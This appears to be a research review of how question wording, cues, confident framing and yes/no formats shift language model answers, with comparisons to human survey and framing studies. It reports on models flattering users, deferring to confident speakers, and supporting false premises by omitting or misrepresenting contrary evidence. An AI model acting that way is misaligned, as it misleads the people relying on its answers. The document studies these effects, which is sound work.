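GPT-4o-mini almost always erred towards the word in the cue, while Sonnet often went the other way. In the paper's examples, the answer should describe Person B, but the cues are about Person A, so a cue that A often spends more implies that B spends less. If the other prompts follow the same pattern, Sonnet may have acted on the cue's meaning, while GPT-4o-mini repeated the key word.

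Some of the answers marked wrong on the cue questions probably reflect confusion over who is being compared with whom. A model might work out correctly that Person A spent more, answer "more", and be marked wrong because the expected answer describes Person B. Shafiei and colleagues noticed something similar when they asked for reasoning in a fixed format. The models often did the sum correctly, then described the result using the word in the cue. The study still shows that cue words change the answers.

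The same confusion could easily arise if a parent asked "Did the placebo group improve less?" and the child answered only "more". A full sentence would show which group the child meant. Letting the models think step by step in ordinary text also helped, bringing most of the directional error rates below 30%, though the cues still had some effect.

### Asking against telling

A parent may pass down a claim for the child to assess instead of a question, and the claim may be worded with some degree of confidence. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how such wording affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

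The study started from 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics, such as whether shorter hospital stays after major surgery lead to better recovery. A model turned each question into ten statements. Two asserted an answer, one yes and the other no. The other eight attributed one of those claims to "I" or "the user", as either a belief or a conviction. Because the features varied in every combination (a factorial design), the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

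GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to each version ten times, in 150 to 200 words. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded every response from 0 to 3 on each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement. Responses to questions scored close to zero, and responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale.

Part of that gap comes from the definition of sycophancy, since a bare question expresses no view and so gives a response less to flatter or agree with. Comparing statements with one another avoids this problem. On the log-odds scale of the researchers' statistical model, where higher means more sycophantic, plain statements scored −0.14, beliefs 0.72 and convictions 0.82. Most of the increase therefore came from saying that somebody held the view, and expressing it more firmly added very little. Attributing the view to "I" instead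 of "the user" made a modest difference (0.88 against 0.66).

Dubois and colleagues then tried turning the statements back into questions before the model responded. They compared this with simply telling the model not to be sycophantic. Converted from log-odds, the results were roughly these:

| Treatment of the statement | Fall in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 46% |
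| Same model rewrites it as a question, then responds | 62% |
| One model rewrites it, another responds to the question | 81% |

The most effective version resembles a handoff in a decomposition tree. It may help because the model that answers never receives the original opinion.

The rewritten questions weren't all neutral. For example, "Lionel Messi is not the greatest footballer of all time" became "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?" The study shows that models flatter less when someone asks a question than when someone states a view. But the topics were chosen to have no correct answers, so it can't show that models are right more often.

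### Deferring to a speaker or reasoning from a premise?

A model can go along with a leading question either because it defers to the person who seems to hold a view or because it reasons from a premise that the question supplies. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) consider it rational for a model to change its answer because of a new argument, but they regard a change made only because somebody sounds certain as giving in to social pressure.

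In a test of six models, nudges phrased as commands had the strongest and most consistent effect on answers, and questions were often the weakest. The effect was measured by comparing how often a model gave an answer when nudged towards it and when nudged away from it. In one task, Llama 4 Scout had to choose the better of two responses. It was about 68 times as likely to choose the first response after a highly confident command towards it as after a command away from it. For an equally confident question, the ratio was about 1.05.

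The newest models react to some of these forms in the opposite way from older ones. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. Changing "Is Luna the better choice?" to "Luna is the better choice, right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol and by 32 in Claude Fable 5. Kim and colleagues' benchmark also includes questions with "right?" added, so these results bear on whether its findings hold for newer models.

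New models still defer to users when the preference is worded differently. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Swapping "right?" for "maybe?" also raised agreement, by 27 points. Parikh concludes that the models resist the wording, since they agree with the same preference when the user phrases it another way. The average effect of "right?" ranged from −1 to −17 points across other wordings of the neutral question, so its exact size doesn't mean much. Since neither cat name is correct, the study measures agreement and not error.

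Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested both mechanisms on a single model, Qwen3.5-27B, using 300 multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly in all seven preliminary tries. Some prompts included only a note asserting a wrong answer. Others followed the note with a persuasive but false argument. The model wrote a few sentences of reasoning before it answered.

| What the prompt added | Error rate, placed before the question | Error rate, placed after the options |
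|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1% |
| Bare note naming a wrong answer | 14% | 22% |
| Same note with a false argument | 67% | 40% |

The bare note gave the model no reasons, so its effect is close to pure deference. Attributing the note to the session's organiser instead of "another participant" raised the error rate by 11 points, and attributing it to a named professor raised it by nearly as much. The argument raised the error rate far more than the bare note did, especially when it came before the question, where a parent would normally put background information.

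Longer reasoning helps only a little when the premise is false. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote five requests for each of about 13,000 claims, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article citing evidence for the claim. Turning on reasoning raised the accuracy of models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2 to 11 points. The models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% when the request demanded an article. The demand for an article isn't a clean test of whether a model treats the claim as true, since the model may write a one-sided article simply because the user asked for one.

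The reasoning could even make things worse when the model used it to argue for the premise. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two models had supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the model left out contrary evidence, chose only the supporting facts or misrepresented them.

In the creatine example, the trial needed 36 people, recruited 40 and analysed only 32. A parent could invite deference by writing, "The lead reviewer is convinced that the sample was large enough. Was it?" It could invite premise-taking by writing, "Given that the trial needed 36 people and recruited 40, was the sample large enough?" The second version contains only true facts and no opinion, but it leads to the wrong answer because it omits that only 32 people were analysed.

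Whether the child is at fault depends on what information it has. If it has the trial report, it should find the 32 and answer no. If it has only the question, "yes" is a sensible answer, and the parent made the mistake. A child has to accept some premises, because the parent's question may be its only source of facts, but it has much less reason to change its answer because the parent sounds confident.

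None of these studies put a leading question inside a working tree, but premise-taking is probably a greater risk there than deference. A subquestion usually arrives without a speaker or a stated opinion, so the child has little to defer to. But it very often comes with background that the parent selected, and a parent with a tentative answer may well include it. Deference is still possible when the parent phrases a subquestion as a command that contains the desired answer, such as "Confirm that the sample was large enough." Bhalla and Gligorić found that commands triggered deference most strongly.

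The two problems also need different fixes. Rewriting "Confirm that the sample was large enough" as "Was the sample large enough?" removes the pressure to agree. But the misleading version about the 40 recruits is already a question, so rewriting it as one would change nothing. Either the parent has to remove the premise before sending the question, or the child has to check whether the premise determines the answer.

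## Why do yes/no questions give unstable answers?

A yes/no subquestion can get an unstable answer even if it contains no hint or premise. Parents often ask yes/no questions because the answers are easy to combine. For example, if a trial is sound only when the sample was large enough and the participants were blinded, a parent can ask about each condition and accept the trial if both answers are yes. But many models lean towards one answer regardless of the question, and the direction and cause of this bias vary between models. The bias matters most when the question is a close call.

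### What a "no" contains

Suppose a child answers "no" whether the parent's question is "Was the sample large enough? Answer yes or no" or "Was the sample too small? Answer yes or no." The two answers contradict each other, and there are at least three possible reasons. The child may be biased toward the word "no", it may be biased toward the last option listed, or it may tend not to affirm what a question proposes. Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" would help only if the order was the cause.

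If the model tends to answer "no", that counts against the trial under the first wording and in its favour under the second. The result can therefore depend on which of two equally natural questions the parent asks.

### Separating the stance from the lean

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used 1.35 million trials to separate these causes. It tested ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, in 23 configurations that differed mainly in how much reasoning was requested. Most of the dilemmas came from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found that models often give the same answer to opposite questions, far more than people do.

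Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping the rule. In the basic test, the model answers one prompt about whether it approves of breaking the rule and, in a separate conversation, another about whether it opposes breaking it. The prompts differ only in that verb, so "yes" to the first and "no" to the second endorse the same action.

These two prompts are a flip pair. Let *p*₊ be the chance that the model endorses the course when "yes" endorses it, and *p*₋ the chance when "no" does. Then

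*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 and *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

Here *z* estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the course) to +1 (always for it), and *b* measures how far the model leans towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative) regardless of which question it gets. Suppose a model says "yes" to the approval question 30% of the time (*p*₊ = 0.3) and "no" to the opposition question 90% of the time (*p*₋ = 0.9). Then *z* = 0.2 and *b* = −0.6, so the model slightly favours the course but leans heavily towards "no". It says "no" to 70% of the approval questions and 90% of the opposition questions, a total of 160%. The total would be 100% if the model treated the questions as opposites, and the extra 60 points are the size of *b*.

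The calculation assumes that approving and opposing are opposites, but a neutral person could sincerely say "no" to both. Huang concedes that forced answers can't fully rule this out, but neutrality alone doesn't explain the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both without reasoning, were close to neutral on nearly all of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, but Sonnet leaned heavily towards the word "no" while GPT-5.4 mini barely leaned either way.

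### Position, word and verdict

To separate position from word, Huang repeated the test with "no" printed before "yes". A preference for the last option now pushes the other way, but a preference for the word "no" doesn't. So

position effect = ½(*b* with "yes" first − *b* with "no" first)

word effect = ½(*b* with "yes" first + *b* with "no" first).

If *b* is −0.6 with "yes" first and −0.2 with "no" first, the position effect is −0.2 and the word effect is −0.4. They add up to the original −0.6.

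The word effect still doesn't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative verdict. Huang therefore had the models answer with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. The prompts varied the verb, which letter meant yes, and which option came first, in all eight combinations. Across these combinations, any preference for a letter or position cancels out, as does the model's moral stance, which leads to a yes with one verb and a no with the other. The remaining effect is a preference for the affirmative verdict, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

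The table shows four models with reasoning turned off. Negative numbers mean a lean towards "no", the last option or the negative verdict.

| Model | Usual test ("yes" printed first) | Position effect | Word effect | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.09 | −0.23 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | −0.04 | +0.11 | +0.26 |
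| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's lean comes almost entirely from the answer word and its position. A score of −0.91 means it said "no" about 95% of the time across the two opposite questions. With "no" printed first, it said "no" about 74% of the time. The exact size of the lean is less certain than the number of trials suggests, because only 43% of the planned sets of matched questions produced a readable answer in every version.

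GPT-5.6-Luna looks nearly unbiased on the usual test, but its verdict attachment was the largest of any configuration. It chose the label that meant yes about 71% of the time, whereas a consistent model would choose it exactly half the time. Huang repeated the test with four other pairs of labels and at three levels of reasoning effort. The attachment was positive in all 15 tests, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

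It is unclear what this means for ordinary yes/no questions. A bias toward affirming should produce extra yeses there, but Luna gave almost none. There is little sign that an opposing bias against the word "yes" cancels it out, since Luna favored the affirmative words when the labels were "I do" and "I do not". Perhaps the bias toward affirming appears mainly when the model has to translate its verdict into a label. Luna may then show little bias when a parent asks for a plain yes or no, but a large one when the parent asks for "A" or "B".

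Luna's result also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. For three configurations, Huang replaced the question with one about the opposite course of action, instead of swapping a single verb. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that include zero, while its score on the usual test went from −0.08 to −0.35. Sonnet 4.5's score barely changed, from −0.91 to −0.96. Sonnet 4.5's lean towards "no" is therefore the more reliable finding, and Luna's +0.42 applies only to the approve/oppose version.

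### Do other labels avoid the problem?

Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters or numbers can introduce new preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*) asked LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model, to choose between two outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. When they changed the original labels for the outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always picked "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed.

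A preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the options aren't balanced. If "Case 2" spares the young more often, a model that always picks "Case 2" will seem to favour the young. Oh and Demberg found this kind of imbalance in the scenarios from an earlier study. Once they balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several traits.

Huang found a similar effect in Claude Opus 5, a newer model than LLaMa2. With reasoning off, Opus chose "B" over "A" about 66% of the time when the meanings of the letters were balanced. It had no detectable preference between "1" and "2", but it preferred "−" to "+" about as strongly as it preferred "B" to "A". No set of labels seems to be neutral for every model, so a parent can't assume that a lettered choice is safer than a yes/no question.

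### Why close calls are the most exposed

A lean can change an answer only if the model isn't already firmly on one side. To test this, Huang needed a measure of each model's stance that didn't use yes or no. The models rated how acceptable each course was, on scales from 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 that ran in both directions. The difference between the ratings of the two courses gives the stance, *θ*, from −1 to +1. Huang then modelled the answers as

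*p*₊ = σ((*θ* + *m*)/*s*) and *p*₋ = σ((*θ* − *m*)/*s*),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The number *m* is how far the response form shifts the effective stance. The number *s* is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other as its stance changes, so a model with a small *s* switches abruptly.

For the word effect in Opus 5 without reasoning, *m* was about −0.23 and *s* about 0.22. On a dilemma where *θ* is zero, the formula gives a 26% chance of endorsing the course when endorsing it takes a "yes" and 74% when it takes a "no". At *θ* = 0.7, Opus's strongest preference for the rule-breaking course in any dilemma, the chances are 89% and 99%. The lean towards "no" is the same in both dilemmas, but it changes far fewer answers in the second.

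A low score on the usual test can therefore mean either that a model's yes/no answers are steady or that the model was rarely close to neutral, which left little room for a lean to show. Gemini 3 Flash scored −0.03, but it was close to neutral on just three of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.4 mini scored +0.01 and was close to neutral on 17, which is better evidence that its yes/no answers are steady.

### What changed when the models could reason

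Reasoning reduced the largest leans. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's score on the usual test went from −0.91 to −0.22. At maximum effort, Opus 5's score went from −0.32 to −0.04, and its other effects were small too.

The other models improved less evenly. Maximum effort nearly removed the position effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from −0.13 to −0.02) but left its word effect at about −0.15. GPT-5.4 mini had no lean without reasoning, but it leaned towards "yes" at low effort (+0.19) and somewhat less at high effort (+0.11). In Luna, verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 as the requested effort rose. The usual test did not show this improvement, as its score stayed between −0.07 and −0.09.

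Reasoning may also help by making near-ties rarer, without making answers to the remaining ones more stable. In Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning cut the size of *m* by 59%, but *s* fell by about as much. The gap between *p*₊ and *p*₋ at an exact tie depends only on *m*/*s*, which hardly changed (−1.1 without reasoning and −1.2 with it). The number of dilemmas near a tie fell from 17 to 13. The estimate of *m*/*s* with reasoning is rough, and Haiku may not be typical.

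Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model does any. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99% of calls. In one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens and typically used seven. Models seem likely to skip reasoning on short yes/no subquestions, so a developer who turns reasoning on for every child should check how many reasoning tokens the children use.

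### How answers in free text compared

Huang also had the models answer in free text what they would do. Two other models read each response and recorded which course of action it chose, if any. They recorded the same choice for 97.5% of the 23,035 responses and never recorded opposite choices. For the rest, at least one of the two models found no clear choice or declined to judge.

The free-text answers ranked the dilemmas in much the same order as the ratings did, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations. Their correlation with *z*, the stance calculated from pairs of opposite yes/no questions, was also 0.87. These correlations would not change if every free-text answer shifted equally towards one course of action, so the free-text answers could still have a lean of their own. But the correlations suggest that most models had a fairly stable stance that a single yes/no answer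 could hide.

Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the weakest match between its free-text answers and *z* (0.70), although those answers matched its ratings well (0.84). Averaging two opposite questions probably recovers less information when the model answers "no" to nearly every question.

### Yes/no questions with a correct answer

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so they can't show whether a yes/no question makes a model less accurate. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on nine classification tasks that have correct answers, all using legal documents. Some tasks needed legal judgment, such as spotting a void clause, while others were mainly linguistic, such as deciding whether a sentence was a definition.

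Braun asked each question in several ways. A neutral version asked, "What kind of clause is this?" and offered the answers "Valid" and "Void". A yes/no version asked, "Is this clause valid?" People tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, so Braun expected more yeses. In English, the models instead answered no more often. The share of answers equivalent to "Void" rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. For Mistral Small 24B, it rose from 20% to 62%.

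Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" itself, mainly because of a version that asked, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Four of the five models answered "no" to this version more often than they had chosen the second option, such as "Void", in the neutral version. But "no" here means that the clause is valid, so it seems that it should be compared with the first option, such as "Valid". All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen that option.

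Huang's formula is a fairer test. Let *p*₊ be the share of "yes" answers to questions like "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", and *p*₋ the share of "no" answers when "agree" is replaced with "disagree". Both answers endorse the first option, which in this example is that the clause is valid. The table applies the formula to Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions.

| Model | Chose the second option when the question named both | "No" to the plain yes/no question | "Yes" to "agree" (*p*₊) | "No" to "disagree" (*p*₋) | *b* |
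|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 67% | 41% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 42% | 22% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 75% | 47% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 38% | 8% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 42% | 43% | −0.02 |

On this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no lean, so Braun's data don't show a general preference for the word "no". The models did reject the first option more often when the question named only that option, whether rejecting it meant answering "no" or "yes". They may apply a stricter standard to a single claim than to a choice between two, or they may have favoured the first option in the neutral version, where Braun always printed the same one first. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

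"Is this clause valid?" and "Is this clause valid or void?" got quite different answers, although they have the same correct answer. The effect on accuracy depends on which mistakes a model was already making. On a confidentiality task, Mistral had wrongly accepted many cases, so extra rejections helped. On a non-compete task, Llama 3.3 70B had wrongly accepted only 2%, so extra rejections mostly did harm.

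The pattern didn't hold in the other languages. In German, the yes/no version made Mistral answer with the equivalent of "Void" 220% more often and GPT-4o 24% less often, and the Polish results were similarly mixed. Each of these languages had only one task, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than the languages. The models are also a generation or more old, and they had to answer in one word.

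### How much carries over to factual subquestions?

Many factual subquestions have a clear answer, so even a strong bias toward "yes" or "no" should rarely change the model's response. For example, a model asked whether a paragraph mentions a placebo will usually give one answer a much higher probability than the other. Similarly, Oh and Demberg found that models stayed accurate across prompt variations on moral questions that involved no dilemma.

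Other subquestions leave more to judgment, such as whether a sample is "large enough", evidence is "strong" or a method is "appropriate". On these, a child may be nearly tied between yes and no even after reading the whole paper. Braun's results suggest that the yes/no format can matter for such questions, since deciding whether a clause is void is a similar judgment. But nobody has fitted Huang's model to factual questions, so we can only infer that uncertainty about a fact behaves like a near-tie between two moral views.

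Switching from yes/no questions to a rating scale might not remove a model's lean towards one answer. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire with items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both, the answers cancel out and its anxiety score is 3, the midpoint. But its average answer is 4, so it leans towards high numbers by 1 point. Such leans accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

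The lean may be smaller than those percentages make it sound, because even a modest lean will account for most of the differences between the models if their "personalities" are very similar. The result still shows that a single rating can be misleading. It doesn't conflict with the fairly stable ratings that Huang found, because Huang subtracted the rating of one course from the rating of its opposite, which cancels a constant preference for high or low numbers.

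Correcting for a model's average lean would work poorly for single nodes. Huang used Haiku 4.5's results on the original dilemmas to predict its leans on ten new ones. The average word effect was close to the prediction (−0.49 against a predicted −0.44), as was the position effect (−0.32 against −0.37). But the predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39.

A measurement of a model's lean can also go out of date. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last option roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's name hadn't changed. The model's score on the approve/oppose test stayed at −0.27.

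## Do the same rewordings move people less?

Rewording a question sometimes moves people less than it moves models. When researchers turn a yes/no question into its opposite, people answer more consistently than most of the models in the same experiments. But framing changes many people's choices too, and people have followed misleading instructions that most models ignored. People and models are hard to compare on plain paraphrases because researchers usually ask people only to check that two wordings mean the same thing, then have models answer them.

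### How far does wording move people?

Survey researchers and psychologists measured the effects of wording decades before language models existed. In experiments in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. Forbidding speeches and not allowing them mean the same thing, but about 20 percentage points more people would "not allow" the speeches than would "forbid" them.

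People tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, a tendency called acquiescence. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, puts it at about 10 percentage points, meaning that the share of people who agree with a statement is that much higher than the share who disagree with its opposite. On Huang's measure for yes/no answers, that is a lean of about +0.10 toward yes. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned toward no, nine times as strongly, while GPT-5.6-Luna's lean was slightly smaller than the human one. The comparison is rough because the questions were different.

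Changing one verb in a question can shift people's estimates. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other, varying the verb. The average guess was about 41 miles per hour when the question used "smashed" and about 32 when it used "contacted."

Framing can have an even larger effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and otherwise would save no one. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain one, compared with 22% when the same options were described in terms of deaths.

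These experiments became famous partly because their effects were large, so a typical rewording probably changes people's answers less. They also compared different groups of people, each shown one wording. A gap of 50 points implies that at least half the people would have chosen differently with the other wording, but it doesn't show how many would have switched in each direction.

### Opposite yes/no questions

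Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

Study 1 compared the models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the interests of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. They also showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, in the 13 that set the greater good against a moral rule, such as whether to allow assisted suicide.

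In Study 2, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again, and most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One question asks whether you leave the call to help, and another asks whether you stay on it. A model that answers "no" to both gives opposite advice about the same situation.

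Study 3 repeated the test with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models, 404 Media reports. The models' gaps were therefore about two to seven times as large as the average gap in people.

The omission bias depends on what the situation requires as well as on how someone describes it. When helping others required action, both models and people chose to help about half the time. When helping meant carrying on as before, the models chose it 99% of the time, while people still chose it about half the time. This difference may reflect a questionable preference for inaction in the models rather than sensitivity to wording.

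Huang's later work suggests that a large lean towards "no" comes almost entirely from the answer word and its position in the prompt, so it is weak evidence about a model's moral views.

Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chat version had both biases. The pretrained version, which had no chat training, had neither. Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, also had neither. Cheung and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for chat probably introduced the biases. This is good evidence for one model family, but it doesn't prove that the pretrained version was consistent, because a model that answered at random would also show no bias.

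The gap between people and models may also have closed since then. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no lean in Huang's tests, even on close calls and without reasoning. But Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than the older models, so newer models haven't consistently improved.

### Survey questions and typos

An early comparison suggested that some rewordings that shift people's answers don't change models' answers, but that models do respond to changes people would ignore. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) modified questions from a US opinion survey in eight ways. Five are known to shift people's answers, such as inviting agreement, swapping "allow" for "forbid", or reversing the options. The other three introduced spelling errors, which shouldn't shift anyone's answer. This produced 2,578 pairs of questions. Nine models, mostly versions of Llama 2, answered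 each question 50 times.

No model shifted its answers in the same direction as people on all five survey biases, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to some typos. Training on human feedback, one of the steps that turn a base model into a chat model, seemed to make the Llama models less responsive to the survey biases but more responsive to typos. In 29 cases, a typo had a significant effect on both a base model and its chat version, and the effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of them.

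Tjuatja and colleagues had no human participants, so their study doesn't show that typos change people's answers less than models'. They took the expected human behaviour from earlier research and compared the direction of the changes but not the size, for which they had no matching human figures. Some of their typos were also severe. In a question about drones, "following" became "flnowolig", which would probably slow readers down and might confuse some.

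The rewordings also sometimes changed more than the intended word. In Tjuatja and colleagues' example for "allow" and "forbid", one question asks whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and the other asks whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. This pair changes the whole description of voting, whereas Schuman and Presser changed one verb. A model that doesn't reproduce the human pattern here may have reasonably treated the two as different questions.

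Rewording a question has less effect on people who feel sure of their opinions. Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether this holds for models by measuring how much a model's 50 answers to the original question varied. In seven of the nine models, that variation had no detectable relationship with how far rewording shifted the answers. This seems to conflict with Huang's finding that close calls are the most susceptible, but variation across repeated answers is a poor measure of how close a call is. A model that strongly favours one option will choose it every time, and so look certain, even if it has hardly any preference on the question itself.

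In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran a similar test on nine newer models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. They altered 62 questions from the World Values Survey in 11 ways, again without a human comparison group. All nine models favoured the last option. People tend to favour the last option when they hear the options read aloud, and the first when they read the list themselves. In this respect the models resembled people listening to a survey, even though they received the options as text.

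Paraphrasing a question changed most models' answers more than replacing five of its words with synonyms did. Larger models were more robust, although the measure exaggerates the difference. Rupprecht and colleagues counted a model as fully robust on a question only if 25 answers to the changed version had exactly the same distribution as 25 answers to the original. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often met this standard on more than half the questions, while Llama 3.2 1B met it on fewer than 5% on average. But a model that was equally likely to choose either of two options, regardless of wording, would produce an exact match only about 11% of the time. Two groups of 25 people would also fail this test on most questions, even if everyone saw the same wording.

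### Misleading instructions and suggested numbers

In one experiment, people responded to wording more than most models did, and rightly so. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, followed up an earlier finding that models did about equally well with sensible, irrelevant and misleading instructions. Two of the researchers had taken that finding as a sign that models don't use instructions as people do. This time they also gave the prompts to people. They collected 597 responses and excluded those from 93 participants who had answered too quickly.

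The basic task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but the misleading instructions asked for something else. In one example, a passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female is a doe. The instruction asks whether the passage shares many words with a sentence that calls a female rabbit a buck. The correct answer is "yes", even though the sentence doesn't follow from the passage. Someone who answers "no" has probably ignored the instruction and judged whether the sentence is true.

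People mostly did what the instruction asked. The open models T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to judge whether the sentence followed, whatever the instruction, and GPT-3.5 did so less. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but its results varied widely between instructions.

People and models behaved similarly when the instruction was irrelevant. When a remark about Middle English grammar came between the two sentences, both usually defaulted to judging whether the second followed from the first. People answered that task correctly 79% of the time, and the four models 67–83%. The researchers had assumed that people would do badly here, but their results showed otherwise.

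The misleading instructions changed the correct answer, so this wasn't strictly a test of wording sensitivity. But it shows why stability alone is a poor goal. A child that always answers the usual form of a question, whatever the wording, will look very stable across paraphrases, but it will also miss the difference between asking whether a trial recruited enough people and asking whether it analysed enough. The models tested are old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current ones would make this mistake.

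A suggested number can move a model's estimate more or less than it moves a person's. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran classic psychology experiments on open models, including one on anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls people's estimates towards it. Bose's index is 0 when the number has no effect and 1 when the estimate moves all the way to it. The human benchmark is about 0.49. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 0 on general-knowledge questions, where it gave the answer it had learned, and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities.

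As Bose notes, following the number is arguably rational when the prompt contains no other information. But in a tree, if a parent includes its own guess in a subquestion and the child can't find the real figure, the child may return the guess, and the parent may treat this as confirmation.

In another test, models followed bad suggestions more than people did. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a game designed for people, in which players spend points to uncover hidden prizes before choosing a basket. Researchers converted it to text and gave it to 14 models. To do well, players must decide which prizes are worth uncovering as well as resist bad suggestions, so the game is less direct evidence about leading questions than a test that changes only the question.

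### Gains and losses

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models and students four scenarios similar to Tversky and Kahneman's. In each, the safe option keeps a third of something for certain, such as $200,000 of a $600,000 fund, and the risky option keeps either all of it or none. Before choosing, participants could open cards with more information, such as each option's cost or worst case.

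The six models made 11,519 choices, and 198 students made 792. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each chose the safe option when the wording described losses instead of gains. The students decided how many cards to open, so their first figure covers choices made after they opened no cards or one card.

| | Gap with no cards | Gap with four cards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
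| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |
| Students | 19 | 6 |

Chandramouli and Gernand decline, for good reasons, to compare the size of the students' gap directly with the models'. The students saw two scenarios worded only as gains and then two others worded only as losses, so part of their gap may come from the topics or from tiredness. The models saw every scenario in both wordings, which removes the effect of topic.

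A fairer comparison uses only the four versions that the students saw. Without cards, every model had a gap of at least 23 points on these versions. The students' gap was 19 points, but with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 30, they may not have been any steadier than the steadiest model. When cards were available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had gaps of 0 to 2 points. Students who opened all four cards had a gap of 6 points, with an interval from −6 to 17, so these two models were at least roughly as steady as those students.

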